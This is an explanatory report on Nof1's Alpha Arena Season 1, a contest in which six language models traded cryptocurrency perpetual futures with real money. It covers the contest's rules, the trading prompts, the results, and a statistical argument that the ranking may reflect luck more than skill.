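# Alpha Arena Season 1: six AI models trading real money on crypto futures, October to November 2025

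## How the contest worked

Alpha Arena is a public contest, run by the New York startup Nof1, in which AI models trade with real money. The first season ran from 17 October to 3 November 2025. Six large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) each received $10,000 and traded cryptocurrency futures on the exchange Hyperliquid, with nobody approving or correcting their orders. The six were GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Grok 4 from xAI, DeepSeek V3.1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Qwen3-Max from Alibaba. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.1 made money, and the other four lost between about 31% and 63% of their $10,000.

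### Nof1 and its reasons

Jay Azhang founded Nof1 in 2023, according to AlleyWatch (2026), a news site for New York startups. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* gives the fullest account of the contest's design. The company published this post in October 2025, while the models were still trading. Nof1 said it was testing whether a language model with little guidance and no training for the task could trade systematically, meaning consistently and based on market data. The "alpha" in the contest's name is traders' jargon for returns above the market's.

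Nof1 objected to the usual tests of AI models, which are fixed sets of exam-like questions. The questions leak into training data, so a model can score well from memory. The usual test of a trading strategy, running it on historical prices, has the same problem in a worse form. Current models learned about the events of March 2020 in training, for example, so a test on prices from that month cannot show how they would have traded without hindsight, as ThinkAdvisor pointed out in a May 2026 Bloomberg story about AI trading contests. Live trading avoids this problem because future prices can't be in the training data.

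A live test does not strictly need real money. Traders often practise on paper, recording imaginary trades at real prices. But Nof1 argued that paper trading misses the difficulties of getting an order filled, including adverse selection, the tendency of better-informed traders to be on the other side of the deal. It picked cryptocurrency for practical reasons: the markets never close and data are plentiful. Hyperliquid was easy to connect to, and its decentralised design lets outsiders check that each trade happened as reported. Nof1 also wanted the attention, since one of its two declared goals was to push AI research towards tests of this kind. (The other was to find out how the models trade by default.)

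Nof1 has a commercial stake in how people read the results. It styles itself as the DeepMind of financial markets, according to Empire's *AI trades on Hyperliquid*, a newsletter issue from the contest's third day. On its site it asked whether investing needs new model architectures or whether existing language models are good enough, and its business is building the new ones. In May 2026 it raised $15 million, bringing its total to $25 million by AlleyWatch's count. SUI Group, a listed company that holds the cryptocurrency SUI, put in $3 million and led the round with the London hedge fund Karatage, whose two founders are SUI Group's chairman and chief investment officer. In its announcement, SUI Group presented the contest as proof of Nof1's thesis that today's models need purpose-built training and infrastructure before they can trade well. It also described a future consumer platform with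 AI agents for trading, and it hopes to use Nof1's models on its own treasury. Azhang made much the same argument to Bloomberg, saying that language models cannot really make money by themselves and need sophisticated software around them.

A contest in which ordinary models mostly lose therefore suits Nof1, the company that runs it. This is not evidence that Nof1 rigged the contest, and the trades are open to inspection. Nof1's interest matters more for the choice of rules and the interpretation of the losses.

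In October 2025, Nof1 posted that it was close to finalising Season 2. SUI Group and ThinkAdvisor reported in May 2026 that the plans included Nof1's own models, web search, longer reasoning and the ability to take several steps before acting, with the consumer platform to follow. Season 2 had still not begun more than a year after Season 1, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contests dated 27 November.

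### Perpetuals, leverage and liquidation

The models traded perpetual futures, or perpetuals, which are contracts that follow the price of an asset such as bitcoin and never expire. A long position gains when the price rises, a short position gains when it falls, and neither requires owning the asset.

An ordinary future settles on a fixed date at the asset's market price, which forces the contract's price toward the asset's as the date approaches. A perpetual has no such date, so exchanges instead use funding payments between traders. When the contract trades above the asset's market price, holders of long positions generally pay holders of short ones, which makes being long less attractive and pulls the contract's price back down. When it trades far enough below, the shorts pay the longs. According to Hyperliquid's *Funding*, the payment is hourly and combines a fixed component of 0.00125%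 of the position, or 12.5 cents an hour on $10,000, with a component that varies with the gap between the two prices.

Traders rarely put up the full value of a position, called its notional value. The money they do put up is the margin, and the ratio of notional value to margin is the leverage. With $1,000 of margin at 10x leverage, a trader holds a $10,000 position and takes the gains and losses on all of it. If the position is long, a 1% fall in the price costs the trader $100, a tenth of the margin.

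The exchange starts to close a losing position before the margin is gone. When the trader's equity drops below a floor called the maintenance margin, the exchange liquidates the position by sending orders to the market to close it. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* puts this floor at between 1.25% and 16.7% of the position, depending on the asset. With a floor of 1.25%, a fall of about 9% triggers liquidation of the $10,000 position at 10x leverage, and a fall of about 3.8% triggers it at 20x. If the market absorbs the orders, the trader keeps what is left of the margin. If it does not and the equity sinks below two-thirds of the floor, a pooled fund takes over the position and the remaining margin.

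How much a trader can lose this way also depends on the margin setting. According to Hyperliquid's *Margining*, the default is cross margin, in which a trader's positions share the account's money as backing. Under isolated margin, each position puts at risk only the money set aside for it.

Hyperliquid charges fees on a position's notional value, both when it is opened and when it is closed, so leverage makes the fees larger relative to the margin. The base rates in *Fees*, the exchange's current schedule, are 0.045% for an order that trades immediately against an existing order and 0.015% for one that waits for another trader to accept it. Opening and closing the $10,000 position with immediate orders therefore costs about $9, or 0.9% of the $1,000 margin. A trader who did this ten times would lose about 9% of the margin to fees even if the price never moved.

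Nof1 allowed leverage because leveraged trading is the main way people use Hyperliquid, produces results faster, and stress-tests a model's risk management. The maximum was 20x, according to Sina.

### The decision loop

Nof1 built a harness, the software and prompts that feed a model data and turn its answers into orders. Every two to three minutes, the harness sent each model a system prompt and a user prompt. The system prompt contained standing instructions on matters such as fees, position sizing and answer format. The user prompt described the current state of the market and the model's account. Over 17 days, each model received about 8,000 to 12,000 calls.

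The market data covered six coins: bitcoin (BTC), ether (ETH), Solana's SOL, BNB, Dogecoin (DOGE) and XRP. In the bitcoin example that Nof1 published, the model got the latest price and the last ten prices at three-minute intervals, which is about half an hour of history. Alongside them came several standard indicators:

- the exponential moving average (EMA), an average of past prices that gives recent ones more weight;
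- the MACD, the gap between a faster and a slower moving average, which traders read as momentum;
- the relative strength index (RSI), a scale from 0 to 100 that compares recent gains with recent losses.

A second block covered a longer period in four-hour steps. It contained ten readings each of MACD and RSI, two moving averages, trading volume and a measure of price volatility. The prompt also gave the funding rate and the open interest (the total size of outstanding contracts). Nof1 described this data in the prompt as including "predictive signals", though most of the indicators are calculated from past prices and add no new information.

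The account section listed the model's total return, available cash and open positions. For each position, it gave the entry price, current gain or loss, liquidation price and the model's exit plan. Nof1 told the models to maximise profit and loss (PnL). To discourage wild risks, it also showed them their Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. Claude's published ratio was 0.018 with the account up 2.6% and 0.026 with the account up 23% after less than three days. These oddly low values suggest that the ratio was calculated per interval of a few minutes, instead of the annual ratio investors would expect, but Nof1's post gives no formula.

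A model could buy to enter a long position, sell to enter a short one, hold, or close a position. To open a position, it had to specify the coin, quantity and leverage, give a short justification, and state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. It also had to provide an exit plan with a profit target, a stop-loss and an invalidation condition. The profit target was the price at which the position would close with a gain, and the stop-loss was the price at which it would close with a loss. The invalidation condition was a signal, chosen in advance, that the reason for the trade no longer held.

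The models received no news and had no tools for searching the web or running calculations in code. They could not add to an open position or sell part of it. They also could not see their earlier decisions, and their only record of past reasoning was the list of open positions with their exit plans. Nof1 wrote that it wanted a hard problem "without setting them up to fail". Azhang later told ForkLog that the company had "intentionally put the models in a difficult position", since language models handle long runs of numbers badly and the models received only numbers. Season 1 therefore tested trading from numerical data with almost no memory, and did not test how the same models would trade with a professional's information and tools.

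Nof1 gave all six models the same prompts and data and left their sampling settings, which control the randomness of the output, at their defaults. Five models ran with reasoning at the highest available setting, so they worked through problems at length before answering. Qwen3-Max, the eventual winner, did not, and Nof1 does not explain why in the post. This difference makes it hard to treat the ranking as a clean comparison.

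Nof1 published the user prompts on its site but not the system prompt, which contained the models' standing instructions. It said only that it might release the system prompt some day. In *nof1.ai Alpha Arena 提示词工程逆向分析*, an outside programmer, wquguru, tried to reconstruct it from public documents and the models' trading patterns. The reconstruction is an informed guess, so we can't tell from it what Nof1 told the models about risk or position size. This matters because Nof1 found the models very sensitive to small changes in wording.

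### One trade from start to finish

Nof1's post follows a single trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude entered the trade at 10:10 a.m. New York time on 19 October, 2,399 minutes into the contest by the prompt's counter. (The contest therefore began at about 6:10 p.m. on 17 October in New York, when it was already the 18th in much of Europe and Asia, so many reports give the later date.) At the time of the trade, Claude's account stood at $10,259, with $8,309 in available cash and one open position, a long in XRP with a notional value of about $12,400.

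Claude went through the indicators coin by coin in its reasoning and chose bitcoin, which it described as breaking upwards out of a narrow range. It proposed to commit 40% of its cash at 20x leverage. Its justification was somewhat selective, citing the positive three-minute MACD but leaving out the four-hour MACD, which was rising but still well below zero. The order was for 0.62 BTC, with a stop-loss at $106,361, a profit target at $111,000 and a confidence of 0.72. The invalidation condition was that the four-hour RSI, then about 45, fell below 40.

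The order filled at $108,026. The price in the prompt had been $107,982.50, so the difference cost Claude about $27, a small instance of the friction that paper trading can miss. The notional value was 0.62 × $108,026, or about $66,980, and the margin was a twentieth of that, about $3,350. Measured against the whole account the position was 6.5 times as large as everything Claude had. The gains and losses before fees follow directly from the quantity:

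| Bitcoin price | Change from entry | Gain or loss | Share of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| $111,000 (profit target) | +2.75% | +$1,844 | +18.0% |
| $109,106 | +1% | +$670 | +6.5% |
| $106,946 | −1% | −$670 | −6.5% |
| $106,361 (stop-loss) | −1.54% | −$1,032 | −10.1% |
| $103,972 (liquidation) | −3.75% | −$2,513 | −24.5% |

Claude had estimated its risk at $997, slightly less than it would have lost at the stop-loss. The liquidation price in the last row comes from Claude's later prompts and matches Hyperliquid's formula for isolated margin with a floor of 1.25%. If the whole account had backed the position, the liquidation price would have been near $93,000. It therefore seems that Claude could have lost at most roughly a third of its account on this trade if the stop-loss had failed.

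The target was further from the entry price than the stop-loss was, so Claude stood to gain more than it risked. But a price with no tendency to rise or fall is more likely to reach the nearer level first, and here it would have hit the target before the stop-loss only about 36% of the time. At those odds, the trade would break even on average before fees and lose money after them. It made sense only if Claude's reading of the indicators improved the odds.

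Claude then held the position for 15 hours and 44 minutes, through 443 consecutive evaluations. At the last one, bitcoin was at $110,857.50, just short of the target, and the account had grown to $12,296, with most of the increase coming from this position. Soon afterwards the price crossed $111,000 and an automatic order closed the trade. The run of holds shows impressive discipline, though the harness made it easier by showing Claude the exit plan at every call and using a standing order to exit at the target.

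Empire reported the proceeds as $68,844 and the profit as $1,807. That profit is $59 less than the difference between the buying and selling values, close to the $61 in fees for two immediate orders of this size at Hyperliquid's base rate. Funding would have added roughly $10 at the rates in Claude's prompts. Empire also called the trade the best of the contest so far, so the example Nof1 chose for its post was far from typical.

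## What happened to the money

### The final balances

Qwen3-Max finished 22.3% up and DeepSeek V3.1 4.9% up. Sina gives final percentages for all six models, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* has matching dollar amounts:

| Model | Return | Gain or loss | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +$2,232 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +4.9% | +$489 | $10,489 |
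| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −$3,081 | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −$4,531 | $5,469 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −$5,671 | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −$6,267 | $3,733 |
| All six | −28.0% | −$16,829 | $43,171 |

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) gives different balances, which it attributes to Azhang's closing announcement. Its figures for Qwen and DeepSeek match the table to within a dollar, but it lists Claude at $5,799, Gemini at $5,445, Grok at $4,208 and GPT-5 at $4,126, which reverses the order of Gemini and Grok. ForkLog noticed that the contest's website showed different numbers but did not explain why.

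The discrepancy may be partly due to swapped labels. Exchanging Gemini's and Grok's names in ForkLog's list brings both balances within $125 of the usual figures, but Claude's is still $1,120 too low and GPT-5's $393 too high. Alternatively, the two sets of figures may have been recorded at different times. ForkLog's balances are lower for Claude and Grok and higher for Gemini and GPT-5. A drop in prices would explain this if Claude and Grok held long positions, Gemini and GPT-5 held short ones, and Qwen and DeepSeek had none open. No source confirms either explanation.

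Coinlive's *China’s AI Bot Crushes American Built ChatGPT in Crypto Trading Contest* gives a third set of figures, citing the data site CoinGlass for a Qwen gain of only $751 and losses for every other model. The percentages in the table seem the safest, since Sina, Protos and a South China Morning Post report relayed by Asianet Newsable all agree on them. The choice of figures hardly changes the broad result. ForkLog's balances add up to $42,298, a combined loss of 29.5%.

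Reports also give different end dates for the season, but only because of time zones. It was scheduled to close at 5 p.m. on 3 November in New York, which was 6 a.m. on 4 November in China. The contest lasted almost exactly 17 days, including the extra hour from American clocks going back on 2 November.

### How the lead changed hands

The balances below come from Empire for 20 October, ShiZhen AI's *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%* for 23 October, and Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* for 31 October.

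| Model | 20 Oct. | 23 Oct. | 31 Oct. | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $10,716 | $13,242 | $13,121 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $13,553 | $12,246 | $14,764 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $12,347 | $8,845 | $8,835 | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | $13,085 | $8,338 | $6,119 | $5,469 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $6,708 | $3,832 | $3,307 | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | $7,189 | $2,751 | $2,473 | $3,733 |

After two and a half days, DeepSeek led, with Grok and Claude close behind, and only GPT-5 and Gemini had lost money. All six models held long positions at that point, with leverage between 8x and 20x. A day earlier, Gemini had shorted 0.3 BTC at $106,646 and closed the trade at a loss of $750 after bitcoin rose to $109,049.

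The market turned on about 22 October, according to Sina. Between 20 and 23 October, Claude lost $3,502 and Grok lost $4,747, which took both below their starting balance. About a week into the contest, Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws* reported that Grok had spent most of it so far long in Dogecoin at 10x leverage. Qwen, meanwhile, moved into first place. Its only position on 20 October was a 20x long in ether worth $42,720, about four times the value of its account.

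By 23 October, Gemini was down 62% and GPT-5 was down 72%. Both recovered slightly by the end of the season, so their entire net loss came in the first six days.

Qwen and DeepSeek then made large gains over a few days. DeepSeek peaked at over $23,000 by 27 October, according to AI World's *AI Agents against the Market* (2025). A Crypto News report, excerpted in Slashdot's *China's DeepSeek and Qwen AI Beat US Rivals In Crypto Trading Contest*, put DeepSeek at $22,900 that Monday and Qwen up 108%. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* put DeepSeek at $22,031 and Qwen at $18,014 around the same time, and said Qwen had briefly led. The two reports may both be right, because an account with positions several times its own size can move by thousands of dollars within hours. Claude and Grok were also briefly in profit again, according to Protos.

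According to AI World, all the models' accounts dropped sharply on 29 October. Two days later DeepSeek had lost more than a third of its peak balance, and by the end of the season it had lost more than half.

Qwen won because DeepSeek lost more money in the final days. DeepSeek was $1,643 ahead of Qwen at the 31 October reading, but it lost $4,275 by the close, while Qwen lost $889. Azhang's announcement that Qwen "pulled ahead at the very end" is true but a little misleading. The two models at the bottom did best over those days, with GPT-5 gaining $1,260 and Gemini $1,022. DeepSeek would probably have won if the contest had stopped on 20, 27 or 31 October.

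Nof1's site also plotted the value of $10,000 put into bitcoin at the start and held, so Sina is wrong to say that Season 1 had no such comparison. The bitcoin line stood at $10,355 on 20 October, behind four of the models. It ended roughly where it began, according to 80eight's *It turns out AI trading bots behave just like humans* (2026), which gives no exact figure. Qwen therefore beat bitcoin clearly, DeepSeek beat it slightly, and the other four did far worse. The comparison is limited because the models could trade five other coins and the bitcoin holding used no leverage. Still, the models' combined loss of 28% is hard to blame on the market alone when bitcoin ended roughly flat.

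### Trades and fees

The number of trades varied more than the returns did. Gemini made 238 trades, according to both Protos and Sina. Qwen made 43, according to Sina, and Claude made 38, according to Protos.

DeepSeek's count of 41 trades comes from a weaker source, *Qwen Wins Alpha Arena AI Trading Battle* (Liana, 2025), a post on the blog of the software vendor iWeaver. The post contains obvious mistakes. It credits GPT-5 to DeepMind, and it says Qwen traded least while giving DeepSeek a lower count. But the 41 is probably right, because the post's win rates fit its trade counts. DeepSeek's 24.4% is 10 wins in 41 trades, and Qwen's 30.2% is 13 in 43.

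| Model | Trades by 23 Oct. | Win rate by 23 Oct. | Trades, whole season | Fees by 31 Oct. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 22 | 31.8% | 43 | $1,565 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9 | 11.1% | 41 | $568 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 16.7% | 38 | $482 |
| Grok 4 | 12 | 8.3% | not reported | $329 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 105 | 26.7% | 238 | $1,284 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 4.5% | not reported | $498 |

By the end, all six win rates were between about 25% and 30%, according to Protos, so even the winner lost money on most of its trades. The results depended on the size of the gains and losses. On 23 October, Qwen's best trade had made $1,453 and its worst had lost $586, ShiZhen AI reported. GPT-5's best had made $265 and its worst had lost $621, and it had won only 2 of its 44 trades. Win rates can also mislead mid-season, because they cover only closed trades, while the account balance includes open ones. By 23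 October, DeepSeek had won one trade in nine but was up 22%.

Fees account for less than a quarter of Gemini's losses, although its frequent trading is the usual explanation for them. Gemini paid $1,331 in fees over the season by Protos' count (13% of its starting capital) and lost $5,671 in total. With the same trades and no fees, it would still have lost about $4,340 and finished behind Claude. The timing doesn't fit the usual explanation well either, because Gemini made more than half of its trades after 23 October, when its account was growing slightly.

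Qwen, the winner, paid $1,654 in fees, even more than Gemini, on fewer than a fifth as many trades. It paid more because its positions were much larger and fees rise with notional value. Qwen paid about $38 per trade and Gemini about $5.60. If both used immediate orders at the exchange's base rates, Qwen's average position was worth about $43,000 and Gemini's about $6,200. Fees took about 43% of what Qwen would otherwise have earned.

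The six models together paid at least $4,860 in fees, about 29% of their combined loss. This total uses final figures for Qwen and Gemini and 31 October figures for the rest. In test runs before the season, Nof1 had found that trading costs dominated the results because models took tiny gains that fees wiped out. During the season, fees were still heavy, but most of the money was lost on trades that were unprofitable even before fees.

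### Copying, betting and the press

The models' accounts were public, so anyone could see their trades, and some people wanted to copy them with their own money. Datawallet published instructions for doing this through HyperDash, a service that automatically repeats another account's Hyperliquid trades. The user pasted in the model's wallet address, chose how much money to commit and set a limit on leverage. Coinpilot also offered copying, according to blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions* (2025).

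Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the crypto exchange Binance, was doubtful. He argued that a trading strategy works best when nobody else has it, since otherwise its users all buy and sell at the same time. But he also thought that enough people trading together might push prices in the direction they had bet on. Copiers in Season 1 also risked joining too late. Someone who started copying DeepSeek's trades in proportion when its account stood at $23,000, and continued until the close, would have lost about 54%.

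Others bet on the contest itself. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) reports that Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events, offered bets on the biggest winner, the biggest loser and whether any model would reach $50,000. No model reached half that amount. On 31 October, Ross bet one dollar that Grok would be the biggest loser. The market put the chance at 1%, while a simple forecasting model Ross had built put it at 9%. GPT-5 finished last, so Ross lost the dollar. Accrue's *Alpha Arena AI trading competition winner?* puts total trading in a market on the winner at about $1.0 million, nearly 17 times the money the models had started with. Under the market's rules, the account values on Nof1's leaderboard at the close decided the bet.

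Much of the press treated the season as a match between China and the United States. About a week in, Bitcoin Magazine reported in a headline that Western models had lost 80% of their capital, which the dated standings do not support. On 23 October the four US models had together lost about 41%, and GPT-5, the worst of them, had lost 72%. The national divide was also more recent than the headlines suggested, since Grok and Claude had both been ahead of Qwen on 20 October.

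After the close, the Chinese outlet Jiemian ran the headline *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. The South China Morning Post, which is owned by Qwen's maker, Alibaba, also covered the win. Asianet Newsable pointed out the ownership when it relayed the Post's report. The Post's figures match those of Protos and Sina, so the conflict of interest matters mainly for how much weight the paper gave the story. Asianet Newsable went further than the figures by taking the results as support for the view that Chinese AI systems are starting to rival Western ones, though the same article quoted Nof1's warning that early results might be luck.

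## Does the ranking show skill or luck?

### The case for skill

Season 1 avoided several problems that make trading results hard to trust. Orders filled at real prices, and the trades were public, so Nof1 could not have reported only the good ones. All six models had the same data and prompts, yet the best and worst returns ended 85 percentage points apart. The two Chinese models took the first two places, which would happen only one time in 15 if the order were random.

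The winners might also have been more skilled. Sina contrasts Qwen, which traded rarely and spent most of the season without a position, with Gemini, which traded constantly. DeepSeek may have had an advantage because the company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades with computer models. Jack Jiang, who directed a similar contest at the University of Hong Kong, argues more generally in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) that the gaps between models become more pronounced when they have to keep interpreting a changing environment. Exam-style tests do not require this.

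Trading less does not fully explain Qwen's result, because Claude made even fewer trades and lost 31%. High-Flyer's success does not show that its methods ended up in a general-purpose language model. People noticed the Chinese models' success only after the fact and would probably have found it just as striking if both had come last, so the one-in-15 chance overstates how surprising the pattern is.

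Leverage can explain the wide spread in returns without any difference in skill. If a coin's price moves randomly by about 2% on a typical day, the moves partly cancel out, typically leaving the price about 8% (2% × √17) up or down after 17 days. A trader whose positions are worth four times the account, as Qwen's were on 20 October, would then typically end the season about 33% up or down. The standard deviation of the six models' returns was similar, at about 34 percentage points.

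### Ross's random traders

Ross tested whether luck could explain the results. Around 27 October, when DeepSeek and Qwen had both roughly doubled their money, Ross wrote a program that traded the same six coins at random, with leverage and trading frequency similar to the models'. Random trading matched the leading model in about 10% of cases.

Ross does not define a case, but the post compares individual simulated paths with the models' results, so the 10% almost certainly refers to a single random trader. DeepSeek was leading a field of six, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of six random traders would do as well. If each independently has a 10% chance, the chance that all six fall short is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, which leaves a 47% chance that at least one matches DeepSeek.

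The 47% figure holds only if the six results are independent. Coin prices tend to rise and fall together, so when the models all hold long positions, as they did on 20 October, their accounts do too. That leaves fewer separate chances for a model to win by luck. If the six accounts behave like three independent traders, the figure drops to 27%, and if they all hold the same positions, it drops to 10%. Models that bet in opposite directions raise the figure, because one tends to gain when another loses. For Season 1, the figure is probably between 10% and 47%, and even 10% would be weak evidence of skill.

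Qwen's simultaneous success is a slightly better argument for skill, because the chance that at least two of six independent random traders reach the leader's level is only about 11%. But Qwen was somewhat below that level, and the same rise in prices may have lifted both accounts. Ross also started the analysis because the models were doing well, and choosing the date for that reason makes their results look more unusual than they are.

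By the end of the season, DeepSeek and Qwen had lost most of these gains. Ross compared the final results with those of random trading and concluded that no model had done better. Ross judged this from a chart, without a formal test, but the conclusion is hard to disagree with because the winner gained 22% and luck alone could easily produce 33%.

The models' average return was −28%, while bitcoin ended roughly flat. Random traders who paid the same fees would have lost about 8% on average, so the models did 20 points worse. Bad luck could plausibly account for this gap. With six results this spread out, the average has a standard error (its typical error due to chance) of about 14 points, so the gap is only 1.4 standard errors.

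### How long a test would need to be

Even a very good trader could hardly have proved it in 17 days. The usual measure of evidence is the t-statistic, which divides the average return by its standard error. After T years, the standard error of the average annual return is the annual volatility divided by √T. This gives a simple formula, where S is the annual Sharpe ratio:

t ≈ S√T

Researchers generally look for a t of at least 2, which a trader without skill would reach only about 2% of the time. Seventeen days is 0.047 years, and the square root of that is 0.216, so a trader would need a Sharpe ratio of about 9 to reach a t of 2 in one season. Most fund managers would be happy with a ratio of 1, which would take about four years to produce a t of 2. The last column of the table shows the chance that a trader is ahead after one season, before fees.

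| Annual Sharpe ratio | Time needed for t = 2 | Chance of a gain after 17 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no skill) | never, on average | 50% |
| 1 | 4 years | 59% |
| 2 | 1 year | 67% |
| 3 | 5 months | 74% |
| 9.3 | 17 days | 98% |

The thousands of decisions each model made do not help much in telling skill from luck. Checking an account every three minutes gives a better measure of its volatility, but its average return still depends only on the first and last balances. Ranking the models is harder than judging one alone, because both results in each comparison are noisy. It would take about eight years of trading to tell apart two independent traders whose Sharpe ratios differ by 1.

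*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested language models on three periods of US stock-market history, each about a year long. The formula predicts that after a year, the 95% confidence interval for a Sharpe ratio will be about 4 points wide, and the median width of Wang's intervals was 3.9. For 17 days, the formula gives an interval about 18 points wide, which is too wide to distinguish a disastrous trader from an impossibly good one.

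While the season was still running, Nof1 said it did not expect any of the models to do well, warned that early successes "may be the result of luck", and listed the small samples and short evaluation period among the season's flaws. It also reported that the models' rankings had changed from one run to another, even though their trading styles were fairly stable. Other tests have the same problem. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for trading strategies, reports that one model trading directly on identical market data can end up with a Sharpe ratio anywhere from −1 to +2.

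### Season 1.5

Nof1's second contest, Season 1.5, gives some idea of whether the first ranking would hold. It ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025, and the models traded contracts that follow the Nasdaq-100 index and US technology stocks such as Tesla, Nvidia and Palantir. Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 returned, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro replaced their predecessors. Two models were added: Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a "mystery model" that turned out to be xAI's Grok 4.20.

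Each model traded under four sets of rules, which ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes:

- New Baseline gave the models news, more market data and a memory.
- Monk Mode put the emphasis on protecting capital and managing risk.
- Situational Awareness showed each model its rank and its rivals' results.
- Max Leverage required high leverage on every trade.

In Season 1.5, every model had a separate $10,000 account under each set of rules, so Nof1 put up $320,000 and got 32 results. Only six accounts were profitable, and together the accounts lost about a third of their money, ThinkAdvisor reported. SUI Group's funding announcement does not clearly separate Season 1.5 from Season 1.

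Grok 4.20 came first, gaining 12.11% across its four accounts. Its best result was a 34.59% gain in Situational Awareness, according to Sina. Season 1's winners, Qwen and DeepSeek, did badly. Aigazine, a minor AI news site, put Qwen at $5,953 and DeepSeek at $5,940 shortly after the close, apparently averaged over the four accounts. GPT-5.1, whose predecessor finished last in Season 1, stood at $8,912.

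Qwen also stopped trading sparingly. In Situational Awareness, which took place in a new market a few weeks later, it made 1,418 trades, while Grok 4.20 made 158. If Qwen's few trades in Season 1 reflected good judgment, that judgment did not carry over.

A student paper by Lu, *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, gives profits and losses from public trading records for seven of the eight models under two of the rule sets. The figures run to about 12 December, after the official close, when the models were still trading. Some of the paper's other tables contain obvious copying errors, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

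| Model | New Baseline | Monk Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | +$366 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | −$1,252 |
| Qwen3-Max | −$4,137 | −$679 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −$5,053 | +$730 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | −$1,915 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −$5,765 | −$1,045 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | −$1,094 |

DeepSeek came first of the seven in Monk Mode and fourth in New Baseline, over the same weeks and with the same stocks. Gemini 3 Pro led the whole contest on the first day, with an average profit of more than $500, but finished with the largest loss in the table. The New Baseline results also give a little support for skill, because Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude, the three models in the table that also traded in Season 1, finished in the same order as they had then. But three models would repeat their order by chance one time in six, and DeepSeek beat Qwen in Monk Mode.

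The different ranking in Season 1.5 does not prove that the first one was luck, because Season 1.5 was even shorter than Season 1 and the assets and information also changed. The 32 results are also not 32 independent tests, because the accounts traded the same few stocks during the same two weeks. Still, if Aigazine's figures are right, anyone who had picked Qwen or DeepSeek because of their Season 1 results would have lost about 40%.

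### Other contests

The University of Hong Kong's contest was longer and had more models. In April 2026, the researchers gave ten models $100,000 each, with the same tools, leverage settings and live market data, and prescribed no strategy. The models traded major currency pairs, precious metals and a US stock index. After six weeks, Qwen had the best result, up 9.9%, and DeepSeek had the worst, down 15.1%. GPT and GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, roughly broke even, while Claude lost substantially.

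Qwen's second win is probably the best evidence for skill from any later contest, but it is weak evidence. The model was Qwen3.5 Plus, a newer version than the one in Alpha Arena, and over only six weeks, a t-statistic of 2 would require an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 6. The university's press release is also inconsistent about the winner, naming Qwen as the top earner and later crediting Kimi with the strongest return. The university cautions there against reading the results as a measure of long-term ability.

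DeepSeek finished last, which counts against its hedge-fund background giving its models an edge. Qwen, Kimi and ByteDance's Seed did best, with 500 to 800 trades each. Grok made about 200 and finished outside the top three, so the results do not favour infrequent trading either.

Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 market-related AI arenas. At least one model made money in every arena, but the median model was profitable in only two, ThinkAdvisor reported. Luck would produce much the same result, because a group of volatile accounts will usually include one that is ahead. Moran considers most of these experiments too short and noisy for firm conclusions. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue who blogs as magis, called the results so far "indistinguishable from random" in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* (2026).

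*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) provides much more evidence from Hyperliquid, the exchange used in Season 1. It covers hundreds of AI agents that users had set up to trade Hyperliquid perpetuals, mostly with imaginary money at live prices. Over one week in August 2026, 15% of the active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary Hyperliquid traders. The researchers also gave several leading models the same 416 recorded trading situations and found no statistically detectable difference in the quality of their decisions.

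In an earlier contest by the same group, results varied widely even though all 3,505 accounts ran the same Qwen model. Owners chose different settings and instructions, and the accounts traded highly speculative tokens with steep fees. About 16% of the accounts made money, and the median account lost half its value.

### What would settle the dispute

One improvement would be to run several copies of each model at the same time. In *Business Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which models trade in a simulated marketplace, each model had ten runs. Differences between models explained 64.8% of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same model explained the rest. Reliability, the share of score variation that reflects lasting differences between models, was 0.89 when scores were averaged over five runs and 0.94 over ten. The same calculation implies about 0.63 for a single run,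 and Alpha Arena gave each model only one run in Season 1.

Parallel runs remove only the luck that comes from a model's own randomness. Ten copies of Qwen that all held ether on 20 October would have gained or lost together, so their average would have looked reliable even though it depended on one price movement. A fair test therefore also needs several years of trading, or at least several periods in which markets behaved differently. Years of live trading are impractical when companies replace their models every few months. Testing on historical data is faster, but researchers then have to account for what the models learned about those periods in training.

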